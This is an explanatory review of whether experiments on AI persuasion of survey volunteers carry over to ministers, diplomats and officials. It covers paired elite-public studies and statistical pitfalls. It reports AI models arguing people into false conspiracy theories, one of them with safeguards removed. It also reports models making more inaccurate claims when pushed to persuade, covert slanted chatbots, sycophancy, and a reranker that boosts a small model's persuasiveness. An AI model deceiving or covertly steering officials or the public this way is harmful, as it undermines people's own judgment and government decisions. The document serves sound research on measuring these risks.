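# Whether AI persuasion results from the public carry over to expert policymakers

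## The question and the terms needed to answer it

AI persuasion is a change in someone's views or choices caused by text that an AI system wrote to produce that change. The AI systems here are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers have spent several years measuring how much a conversation with one of these models changes an ordinary adult's opinion on issues such as immigration or the minimum wage. The change can be large. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems shifted people's views further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Governments have meanwhile begun to use the same systems for advice. Would the same conversation change the views of a minister, a diplomat or a general as much, less, or in a different way?

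The existing experiments cannot answer that directly because they recruited ordinary adults rather than expert policymakers. Hackenburg and colleagues found their participants through Prolific, a website where adults sign up for paid research, and paid them about £12 an hour. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) drew the 12,988 people in its first experiment from the same site. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), probably the largest study of its kind, used British crowd-workers who received a fixed fee. "The public" here therefore means ordinary adults who take part in paid studies, a somewhat narrower group than the term suggests. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently.

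Researchers rarely ran experiments on policymakers even before chatbots. Hafner-Burton, Hughes and Victor (2013) complained in *The Cognitive Revolution and the Political Psychology of Elite Decision Making* that nearly all experimental work on complex and risky decisions used university students, even though a small political elite decides whether to threaten war or change economic policy. Elites are busy and dislike revealing how they make decisions. According to Dietrich, Hardt and Swedlund (2021), in *How to Make Elite Experiments Work in International Relations*, many scholars of international relations long dismissed experiments on elites as too costly, too risky or too hard to arrange.

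A finding transfers if it also holds in a group and setting other than the one where researchers measured it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, on public policy, finance and health. Results differed by country and subject, so a finding about crowd-workers in one country may not hold for those in another. It also needs checking before anyone applies it to a foreign ministry.

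### Argument, advice and manipulation

People use "AI persuasion" loosely for at least three activities: arguing for a position, giving requested advice, and manipulating by deception. These activities carry different risks, and an official might resist one but be swayed by another.

Writers usually take the distinction between argument and manipulation from El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They treat persuasion as any influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits mental shortcuts and biases, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception is a special case of manipulation that plants false beliefs. Some writers use the words more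 narrowly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, keeps "persuasion" for reasons that people can inspect and reject.

Rational argument and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. The experiments have the same problem. Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade by providing information, which sounds like rational argument. Yet the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants' sense that the other party had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false. A measured effect of "argument" can therefore include the effect of misinformation that the researchers didn't ask for.

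Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate the two by varying the model's instructions. They gave the model a covert goal in every conversation. In one version they also told it to use specific manipulative techniques, and in the other they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive. A comparison group read slanted information cards instead of talking to a model. How often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how much it changed people's minds, so counting those techniques in a transcript is a poor way to estimate influence.

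Advice differs from both because the user starts the exchange and wants help with a question or decision. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), participants facing a policy question could ask a chatbot to explain the proposal, list pros and cons, or debate it with them. This is closer to how a civil servant uses a chatbot at work. But advice can carry a slant that the user didn't request. In the University of Washington's *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views*, Democrats and Republicans made political decisions with help from the ordinary ChatGPT, a version with a liberal bias or a version with a conservative bias.

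Open and covert persuasion can differ in the size of their effects as well as in their ethics. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others had a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes about a tenth as far as the one open conversation. Estimates from open debate may therefore be a poor guide to how much a slanted assistant would influence an official who uses it.

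Advice can also go wrong through sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to support what its user already thinks. A sycophantic adviser changes no minds, so it scores zero in a persuasion experiment, but it may make a minister far more certain of a bad plan.

### Who counts as a policymaker

A policymaker is a person whose job includes making or shaping government decisions, such as a politician, civil servant, diplomat or senior military officer. Researchers who study "political elites" define the term differently. *How Responsive are Political Elites?* (Costa, 2017) includes elected, appointed and civil service officials at every level of government, even municipal bureaucrats. Dietrich and colleagues restrict it to core decision-makers in top positions, such as legislators, senior judges, ambassadors and prime ministers. The broader definition yields far more evidence, but most of it is about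 people whom foreign governments would have little reason to influence. Results from town councillors are weaker evidence about a cabinet than about politicians in general.

Policymakers differ from the public in expertise, experience of office and power, which do not always occur together. Expertise is knowledge of a subject. Experience of office is practice at making decisions with political consequences. Power is the ability to put a decision into effect. A newly appointed defence minister, for example, may have power but very little expertise. Retired ambassadors no longer have power, despite their decades of experience.

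Expertise might help people spot weak arguments about their own subject, but not necessarily about other subjects. Hafner-Burton and colleagues report that experienced elites tend to bargain more skilfully than novices but are also more prone to overconfidence. An overconfident official could dismiss a sound argument from an AI, or miss the flaws in a bad one because they trust their ability to spot them.

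Holding power may not change how people think very much, but it may still change what happens after they change their minds. For example, an ambassador negotiates within instructions from the capital, and an elected politician has to think about the next election, as Dietrich and colleagues point out.

Asking members of the public to imagine that they hold office does not make them a substitute for real policymakers. Dietrich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Renshon and Kertzer in which members of the public took on the role of decision-maker, and hawks became more hawkish and doves more dovish.

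### How the experiments measure persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues used a typical design. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on scales from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or an AI that chatted about a non-political topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposal again.

This is a randomised experiment because people are assigned to the groups at random. With enough people, chance spreads age, party, stubbornness and everything else about evenly across the groups, so a later difference between them comes from the conversations. The people who have the neutral chat are the control group. Their ratings show what happens when someone only talks to a chatbot and answers the same questions twice.

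A percentage-point (pp) effect is the shift on the 0 to 100 scale compared with that control group. Suppose both groups start at an average of 40, the persuaded group ends at 52 and the control group at 42. The effect is 52 − 42 = 10 pp, not 12, because the persuaded group would have moved 2 points anyway. This is an average, so it could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a tenth of the group moved from one end of the scale to the other and the rest didn't move. Some studies, including Kalla, also use percentage points for yes-or-no questions, where they measure the difference in the share of people giving an answer. The two kinds of figure are not directly comparable.

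A moderator is a trait of the person or the setting that makes an effect larger or smaller. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI help with decisions, people with more investment expertise moved less towards the AI's advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who rated themselves expert in physics, logic or probability were no better than others at resisting the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 possible moderators of the AI's lead over human persuaders and found support for only two, the participant's starting attitude and their knowledge of the issue. The lead was smaller among better-informed people but did not disappear.

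All such findings are hard to interpret because experimenters can randomly assign the conversation but not expertise. Skilled investors may also be older, richer or more confident, and any of those differences could explain why the conversation moved them less. Being a policymaker is also a moderator that experimenters cannot assign.

The best available tool is the paired experiment, which runs the same experiment on policymakers and on the public. The gap between the two effects measures transfer. If a message moves the public by 10 percentage points and officials by 6, the gap is 4 points. The gap is always less certain than either effect alone because it includes the sampling error of both, and samples of officials tend to be small. A review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer drew on 162 such comparisons, and Guntermann and Lenz (2022) re-examined it in *Replication of "Re-Assessing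 Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*.

### The argument for transfer

The case for carrying the results over from the public to policymakers has five premises.

1. AI moves the public.
2. Policymakers respond to the same treatments as the public does, a treatment being whatever the experimenters give to one group and withhold from the other.
3. Neither expertise nor political motives cancel the effect.
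4. Policymakers meet AI in conditions like those tested, and heed it.
5. A changed view changes a decision.

If all five premises hold, AI systems can change what governments do by talking to the people who run them. Premises 1 to 3 alone would support only the narrower conclusion that officials who had such a conversation in a study would change their ratings.

Premise 1 has by far the most evidence behind it. Premise 2 relies on paired experiments that predate persuasive chatbots and tested other treatments, so a general likeness between officials and the public might not extend to a long argument with a chatbot. Premise 3 is separate because the likeness could break down on the subjects that matter here, those an official knows well or has staked a career on. Political motives work through motivated reasoning, which is judging information by whether it supports a conclusion one wants to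 reach. Persuasion is hard when it depends on uncongenial information, meaning information that contradicts what the reader already believes or wants.

Critics of the persuasion research have focused on premise 4. Paid participants stay for the conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues concede that a median of 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Simon thinks that getting attention in the first place is the harder part of persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that success in studies has not turned into influence in the real world. These objections are strongest against unsolicited mass campaigns. An official who opens a chatbot to prepare a briefing is already giving it their attention, though perhaps not to hear an argument.

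Automation bias means following a machine's incorrect advice. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct advice, or trusting its advice less than the same advice from a person. Both could occur in one ministry, or even in one official on different days. Automation bias would raise an estimate of AI's influence on policymakers, while algorithm aversion would lower it.

Premise 5 can fail even if the conversation fully persuades the official. The official may lack the authority to act, colleagues may overrule them, or the new view may have faded by the time of the decision.

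If officials respond to AI persuasion differently from the public, they could be either less or more susceptible to it. They might be more susceptible if, for instance, they rely on a chatbot daily under time pressure.

### How much direct evidence exists

An experiment could test the first three premises together by randomly assigning serving officials to argue with a current language model or have a control conversation, then comparing their views afterwards. A search of published work up to early December 2026 found no such experiment on senior officials, diplomats or military commanders. A government or an AI company may have run one and kept the results private.

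Some published exercises come close to testing AI persuasion on experts. In early 2023, the think tank CSIS ran crisis simulations, designed as a randomised trial, with players who had at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI, but no AI system tried to persuade them. In August 2025, the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* called for more experimental wargames, arguing that understanding how AI influences real people making hard decisions should be a top priority.

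The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes an exercise three months later in which NATO defence attachés did face a language model, which ran the Russian side in a fictional Arctic crisis. The organisers wanted to know whether an off-the-shelf system could play a credible adversary, and said they were not evaluating the attachés' decisions.

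## What AI persuasion experiments on the public have found

The first premise in the argument for transfer, that AI changes the public's views, has strong support. In every large experiment described here, people who talked with a recent AI model shifted towards the position it argued for, except where the model declined to argue it. Researchers agree less about why AI persuades so well. If it works by telling people things they have never heard, it might have little effect on a policymaker who has worked on the subject for twenty years.

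### AI against expert human persuaders

In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with unusually strong human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. They published their main analysis plans before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from picking the most flattering analysis afterwards.

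Three of the experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and five groups of people took the human side:

- Ordinary Prolific workers, who had no time to prepare.
- Selected workers, the best performers in a three-week persuasion tournament that 1,154 people entered.
- Elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research.
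- Coached debaters, 43 of the same people, who came back after eight hours with a training tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place.
- Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour.

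The table shows how far each group moved people's ratings compared with the control group, and how much further the AI moved them than that group did. The AI's lead over coached debaters comes only from the experiment that included those debaters, while its other leads use pooled data from all three experiments.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
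| Ordinary workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points. Its lead over the elite debaters has a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 3.1 to 6.1 points, so chance is a poor explanation for the lead. Coaching made the debaters write longer messages with more factual claims, but it improved their results by only about 1 point, and that gain could be chance.

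Group averages might hide a few unusually persuasive individuals, so the researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The largest was a coached debater's, at 9.9 points, which was 4 points below the AI's. The AI outperformed the human persuaders on all ten proposals. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader.

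The setting suited the AI because the conversations took place in a text window, nobody could paste in prepared material, and the human persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. Canvassers normally work face to face, where they can use their voice and read the other person's expression. The researchers acknowledge that the result therefore covers written conversation between strangers.

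Even with that limit, the comparison with skilled people is useful for thinking about government, because ministers and senior officials already hear from lobbyists, advocates and foreign diplomats. An AI that only matched a good human advocate would add little to the pressure on them, but one that is well ahead of champion debaters, at least in writing, could add more.

### Donations and how long the effect lasted

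Hackenburg and colleagues used real money in their fourth experiment because people can move a survey slider without giving anything up. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, some talked to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Others talked to Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

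On average, people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more to a well-known children's charity than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's advantage therefore extends from opinions to at least one kind of behaviour, although donating part of a small windfall is very different from changing a policy.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Five to ten months after the conversation, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated their proposals again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers still had a detectable influence.

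The researchers had not planned this follow-up in advance, so it deserves a little less weight than the main results. It still helps with a common worry about such studies, that participants give the answer they think the researchers want, because they would have little reason to keep that up many months later. But only about one-seventh of the effect remained, so a single conversation has little influence left by the time most slow decisions are made.

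### Why AI persuades so well

The proposed explanation starts with the AI's speed. In the first experiment, the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. Longer replies have room for more checkable factual claims, such as a statistic or the outcome of a policy in another country. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation.

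Hackenburg and colleagues tested the explanation in the second experiment by slowing down one version of the AI, which had to write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. It made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Participants also rated the slowed AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less from it. They felt less understood too, but that drop was only about half as large.

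The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI. The average number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were, and the average number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

This is good evidence, but not proof. Slowing the AI changed the length and pace of its messages as well as the number of claims, and gave participants more time to think of objections. The 89% also comes from only 13 group averages, which usually fit a trend more closely than individual results do.

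Even if the number of claims is what matters, the reason is unclear. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart, and each suggests something different about officials. More arguments should do little to persuade someone who has already heard every argument on pension reform, but they might easily sway a tired official who judges a briefing by how much evidence it seems to contain.

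An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had pointed to the same explanation. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and randomly assigned each model one of eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that campaigners regard highly, such as reframing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction. On average, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

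The authors' abstract reports 76,977 participants, but a summary of the journal version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports 42,357. The larger number may count some people more than once because they took part repeatedly.

In the same experiments, personalization and model size added less to persuasion than many people fear. Giving the models personal information about each participant, so they could tailor their messages, added less than half a point on average. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were only about 1.6 points more persuasive.

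Further training after a model was built mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how persuasive each of at least a dozen draft replies would be, and sent the reply it ranked highest. This raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group that wanted to influence officials would not necessarily need the best commercial systems.

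Participants who talked with a model changed their views 41% to 52% more than those who read a 200-word message by the same model. This suggests that a chatbot could influence a ministry more than an AI-written memo, though nobody in these experiments read anything as long as a real briefing.

More persuasion tended to come with less accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The false claims probably didn't cause the extra persuasion, because another model became no more persuasive when told to make things up. The errors seem to be a by-product of pushing a model to produce as many claims as it can.

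### Elections and campaign advertisements

In the United States, opinions about presidential candidates were harder to shift than opinions about policy details, as might be expected. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that talking for about six minutes with a model that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

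*Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the reviewers' reports and authors' replies published by Nature, discusses drafts that put the overall effect at 2 to 3 points in the United States and around 10 in Canada and Poland. Shifts were also far larger on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, which most voters had thought about much less, than in the presidential race. The authors suggested that further facts made little difference to Americans because they had already heard so much about Donald Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris.

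If that suggestion is right, the 13 points that Hackenburg and colleagues measured on policy proposals would be a poor guide to how far AI could move an official on a question the official has spent a career on. The American figure might be closer. But this is only a suggestion, because the three countries also differ in their parties, voting systems and level of polarisation.

Lin and colleagues tested the role of facts by forbidding the model to use any, which made it much less persuasive in Canada and Poland. Forbidding it to personalise its arguments, which they tried only in Poland, made no significant difference. One reviewer objected that the no-facts instruction also banned critical thinking and reasoned argument, and might have impaired the model more generally. This is a strong objection, because forbidding a model to reason weakens more than its ability to cite evidence.

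*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* provides the best evidence against the simple "more facts" account. Its two experiments covered 19,145 people, seven models and two American policy questions. The researchers told models to supply information, using the instruction that had worked best in the earlier British study, and found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly more persuasive, but it nearly halved GPT-5's effect. The researchers also rated 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. The use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how much people changed their views, while suggesting a concrete action, such as contacting a representative, had the strongest link to that change.

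The two sets of findings contradict each other less than they seem to. Rating how prominently a conversation uses evidence is different from counting its claims, and two policy questions are a narrow base compared with 707. Still, a model can persuade well without being instructed to pile up facts, so there is more than one way for a model to persuade.

Those American experiments were designed mainly to compare AI with real campaign advertisements. On whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, a conversation with AI raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and an advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the increases were 13.6 points for AI and 5.9 for the advertisement, although the latter is an estimate from an earlier study because the video failed to play. These figures are changes in the share of people who agreed, not shifts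 on the 0 to 100 scale.

The advertisements lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation ran to seven turns and more than 600 words from the chatbot. Some of the AI's advantage over the advertisements may come from holding people's attention for longer.

### Arguing for things that are false

An adversary trying to influence a government might need it to believe something untrue. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI can persuade people of false claims in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four studies, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model then argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false.

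In the first study, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 0 to 100 scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance, so arguing for the truth had no clear advantage on average, although very large changes of mind were more common when the AI argued against the theory. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place gave similar results.

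The developer's choices made a large difference. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect when arguing for conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against them barely changed. In the last study, which used newer models with the developers' normal settings, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction to argue for it, so belief fell by 14 points.

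The accuracy rule did not fully prevent GPT-4o from misleading people, because the model could still choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. This kind of persuasion may be more relevant to officials, since a ministry can check a false statistic, but checking each sentence of a selective account may turn up no errors.

Immediate correction worked well. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, participants read a warning that it might have misled them and then talked to a second AI that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first study, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, someone would have to notice that an official had been misled before correcting them.

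### Why earlier comparisons found no advantage

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found practically no difference between AI and human persuaders. The average gap was 0.02 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally spread.

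This does not contradict the first premise. The meta-analysis compared AI with people, so an AI that persuaded as well as a human would score zero. It also covered older systems, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7, and seven of its twelve comparisons used a single written message with no chance to reply. Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models in live conversation, where writing quickly helps most.

The results also varied widely around the average, and chance in sampling explains only about a quarter of that variation. The AI did better than people in some studies and worse in others. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences by the model, the subject and whether people could reply. Together these factors accounted for most of the variation, and live conversation did much better than single messages. But as they warn, an analysis with that many factors and only twelve results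 can fit almost anything, and this one even ranked GPT-3 models above GPT-4 models.

The size of AI's persuasive effect depends heavily on the experimental set-up. If a different model or format can move AI from matching human persuaders to clearly outperforming them, testing policymakers instead of the public could matter just as much.

### Who took part and what they had at stake

Nearly everyone in these experiments was a paid survey volunteer, and many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants came back for several sessions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, people could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee, but they stayed for nine minutes on average. Costello and colleagues recruited through a marketplace called Cint and needed several layers of screening because bots and inattentive respondents are common there. Every study in the meta-analysis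 used Prolific, Lucid or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Hölbling and colleagues caution against generalising to people outside rich Western countries, or even outside the United States.

Some designs narrowed the group further. To compare arguments for and against a theory fairly, Costello and colleagues kept only people who rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100, which excluded everyone with a firm view. Politicians and officials often have firm views, or at least firm public positions, on the issues they handle.

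The Nature reviewers questioned whether the findings would apply to other populations. One pointed out that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot on a survey site, where they expect to complete a task, may be unusually open to new arguments. The same reviewer asked whether differences in political interest and digital skills would change the results. Lin and colleagues conceded that people who join survey panels and choose studies about AI may show larger effects than others. They also cited their new Canadian and Polish experiments as evidence that the findings generalise.

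Those experiments show that the effect occurs across countries and electoral systems. They provide much less evidence about whether it holds across occupations, because the new participants were also survey volunteers. Nature Asia (2025) adds that participants in the election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would appear in real politics. An official using a chatbot for research might not be warned of this.

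A few differences between participants hint at how officials might respond, but the evidence is mixed. In the election experiments, people who were more involved in politics were persuaded less, but still to some extent. In the conspiracy studies, people who trusted AI were persuaded more, and people who used it often were persuaded less. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test politicians as an audience, and mention them only as people who might persuade others better than the study's debaters did.

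Participants had little at stake in any of these experiments. The most anyone could lose by being persuaded was the £1 bonus in the donation experiment, and nobody had to defend a new opinion to a party, a department or the press. Lin and colleagues debriefed their American participants before election day to avoid affecting real votes, so they measured intentions rather than behaviour.

Costello and colleagues came closest to that. They asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to promote it publicly fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for it, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share willing to promote it rose by only about 9, which could be due to chance. People seem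 to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe, and policymakers mostly act on their opinions in front of other people.

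## Whether officials respond to experiments as the public does

Using AI persuasion experiments on survey volunteers to predict how officials in a ministry will respond depends on premise 2, that policymakers respond to the same treatments as the public does. Political scientists have tested this premise with paired experiments that used opinion polls, newspaper articles and invented scenarios rather than chatbots. The two groups usually move in the same direction. It is much less certain that they move by the same amount, and the best-known evidence that they do is weaker than it first appears.

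### How to carry a result from one group to another

Suppose officials differ from the public only in their mix of people, with more graduates, say, or more people who follow politics closely. Researchers could then forecast the effect on officials without testing any. They would divide the public sample into subgroups, measure the effect in each one, and average those effects again using each subgroup's share among officials. This is called reweighting:

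forecast for officials = the sum, over all subgroups, of (share of officials in the subgroup × effect on that subgroup of the public)

In an invented example, a conversation with an AI moves people who know little about an issue by 14 points, people with moderate knowledge by 12, and people who know a lot by 10. The public divides evenly among the three subgroups, so the average effect on the public is 12 points. Among officials, 5% know little, 15% have moderate knowledge and 80% know a lot. The forecast for officials is therefore 0.05 × 14 + 0.15 × 12 + 0.80 × 10 = 10.5 points.

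Officials in this example know far more than the public, yet the forecast drops by only 1.5 points. Even if every official knew a lot, it would drop only to 10, because reweighting cannot give an answer outside the range researchers found among the public.

The method assumes that people in the same subgroup respond alike whether or not they are officials. A retired teacher who reads widely about pensions and the civil servant who runs the pensions department both count as knowing a lot, so the forecast for each is 10 points. But the civil servant may have heard the AI's arguments many times from lobbyists, or may dread explaining a change of mind to a minister. If the job alters the response, the forecast is wrong, and data from the public would not show the error.

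Reweighting also fails if some officials resemble nobody in the public sample. Suppose the 80% of officials who know a lot are career specialists who never join survey panels. The other two subgroups contribute 0.7 + 1.8 = 2.5 points to the forecast, and the specialists contribute 0.8 times an unknown number. If specialists don't move at all, the forecast is 2.5 points. If they move as much as the least informed members of the public, it is 13.7. Recruiting another 10,000 crowd-workers would not narrow that range. Researchers could extend the trend from 14, 12 and 10 and guess 8 for specialists, but they would not have tested any.

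The forecast is also less precise, even when the sample includes the right sort of people. In the first example, a third of the participants account for 80% of the forecast. If responses vary equally within each subgroup, the forecast is about as uncertain as a plain average from half as many people.

### Kertzer's 162 comparisons

Testing officials directly avoids most of the guesswork in applying results from the public to them. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer collected 162 treatments from 26 studies that ran paired experiments on political elites and on ordinary citizens or convenience samples. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each treatment, Kertzer tested whether chance could explain the difference between its effects on the two groups.

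By the usual statistical standard, 39 of the 162 gaps (24%) were significant, meaning larger than chance would readily produce. When no real gap exists, about one comparison in twenty still meets that standard, so 162 comparisons could produce about eight false positives. Kertzer therefore applied a correction that limits the expected proportion of false positives among the significant results, and 19 gaps (11.7%) remained significant. Kertzer concluded that effects on elites did not differ significantly in size from effects on the public in 88% of comparisons.

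Kertzer also compared the opinions the two groups hold when nobody is trying to change them. This analysis used 1,504 matched questions on foreign policy from American surveys between 1975 and 2018, with 5,741 foreign policy leaders and 20,479 members of the public. The correlation between the two groups' answers, which would be 1 if they rose and fell together perfectly, ranged from 0.38 to 0.80 depending on the year. After Kertzer adjusted for differences between the groups in age, education and other characteristics, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the difference between elite and public opinion may therefore come from the kinds of people who become elites.

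That is encouraging for reweighting because it suggests that ordinary traits account for much of the difference. But it concerns what people already think, and two groups with the same opinion of a trade agreement can still respond differently to an argument against it.

### Why a missing gap proves little

Guntermann and Lenz repeated the analysis of the experiments with two changes. They first removed 23 treatments that they thought did not belong. Twelve of these came from a study of newspaper opinion pieces and tested whether an article on one issue changed views on a different issue, which the original researchers had never expected. The proportion of significant gaps stayed at 12%. Guntermann and Lenz then combined closely similar treatments within each study, because many of the elite samples were very small. This reduced 139 comparisons to 90 more precise ones, but the number of significant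 gaps rose from 16 to 21 (23% of the 90), as one would expect if small samples had been hiding real differences.

Guntermann and Lenz judged that Kertzer's conclusion still held after both changes. The average size of the gap stayed almost the same, although a few very large studies with effects near zero dominate that average.

Their more serious objection is that most of the treatments had no detectable effect on either group. Only 28 had a significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on elites. Their report is inconsistent about the total number of treatments, so the 28 could be anything from a sixth to a third of them. A treatment that affects neither group will show no gap between them, even if they would respond differently to one that worked.

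The gaps become more common among treatments that worked:

| Treatments compared | Number | Significant gaps after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's original set | 162 | 12% |
| After exclusions and combining | 90 | 23% |
| Leaving out well-known psychological biases | 66 | 30% |
| Those that moved the public | 28 | 43% |
| Those that moved elites | 30 | 63% |

Researchers can ask participants a question to check that they noticed and understood a treatment, but reported doing so for only 13 of the 139 treatments. Six of those 13 showed a significant gap. If a treatment without such a check has no effect, people may have considered the message and rejected it, or they may have skipped it.

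Small samples are the other reason why "no significant difference" does not mean "no difference". In another invented case, a chatbot's true effect is 10 points on the public and only 5 on officials. The study of the public is large, with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 1 point. The study of officials is small, with a standard error of 4. The gap between the two effects therefore has a standard error of about 4.1 points. Even if the researchers measured both effects exactly, they would report a gap of 5 points with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 13, which includes zero.

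That interval includes zero, so the researchers would report no significant difference. But it also includes 10, the gap they would expect if officials had not changed their views at all. An experiment of this size would miss the real gap about three times in four. Real studies may do worse, since Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has an 11% chance of detecting the effect being tested.

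Selecting only the treatments that worked can make gaps between the two groups look larger than they are. Suppose a treatment moves both the public and elites by exactly 4 points, and studies of the public have a standard error of 3 points. An estimate must reach about 5.9 points to be significant, so every significant estimate overstates the effect, and the average among them would be 7.7 points. The elite estimates for the same treatments were not selected for significance and would still average 4 points, so a gap of 3.7 points would appear where none exists. The distortion is worse for small samples, which may partly explain why the figure for treatments that moved elites is as high as 63%.

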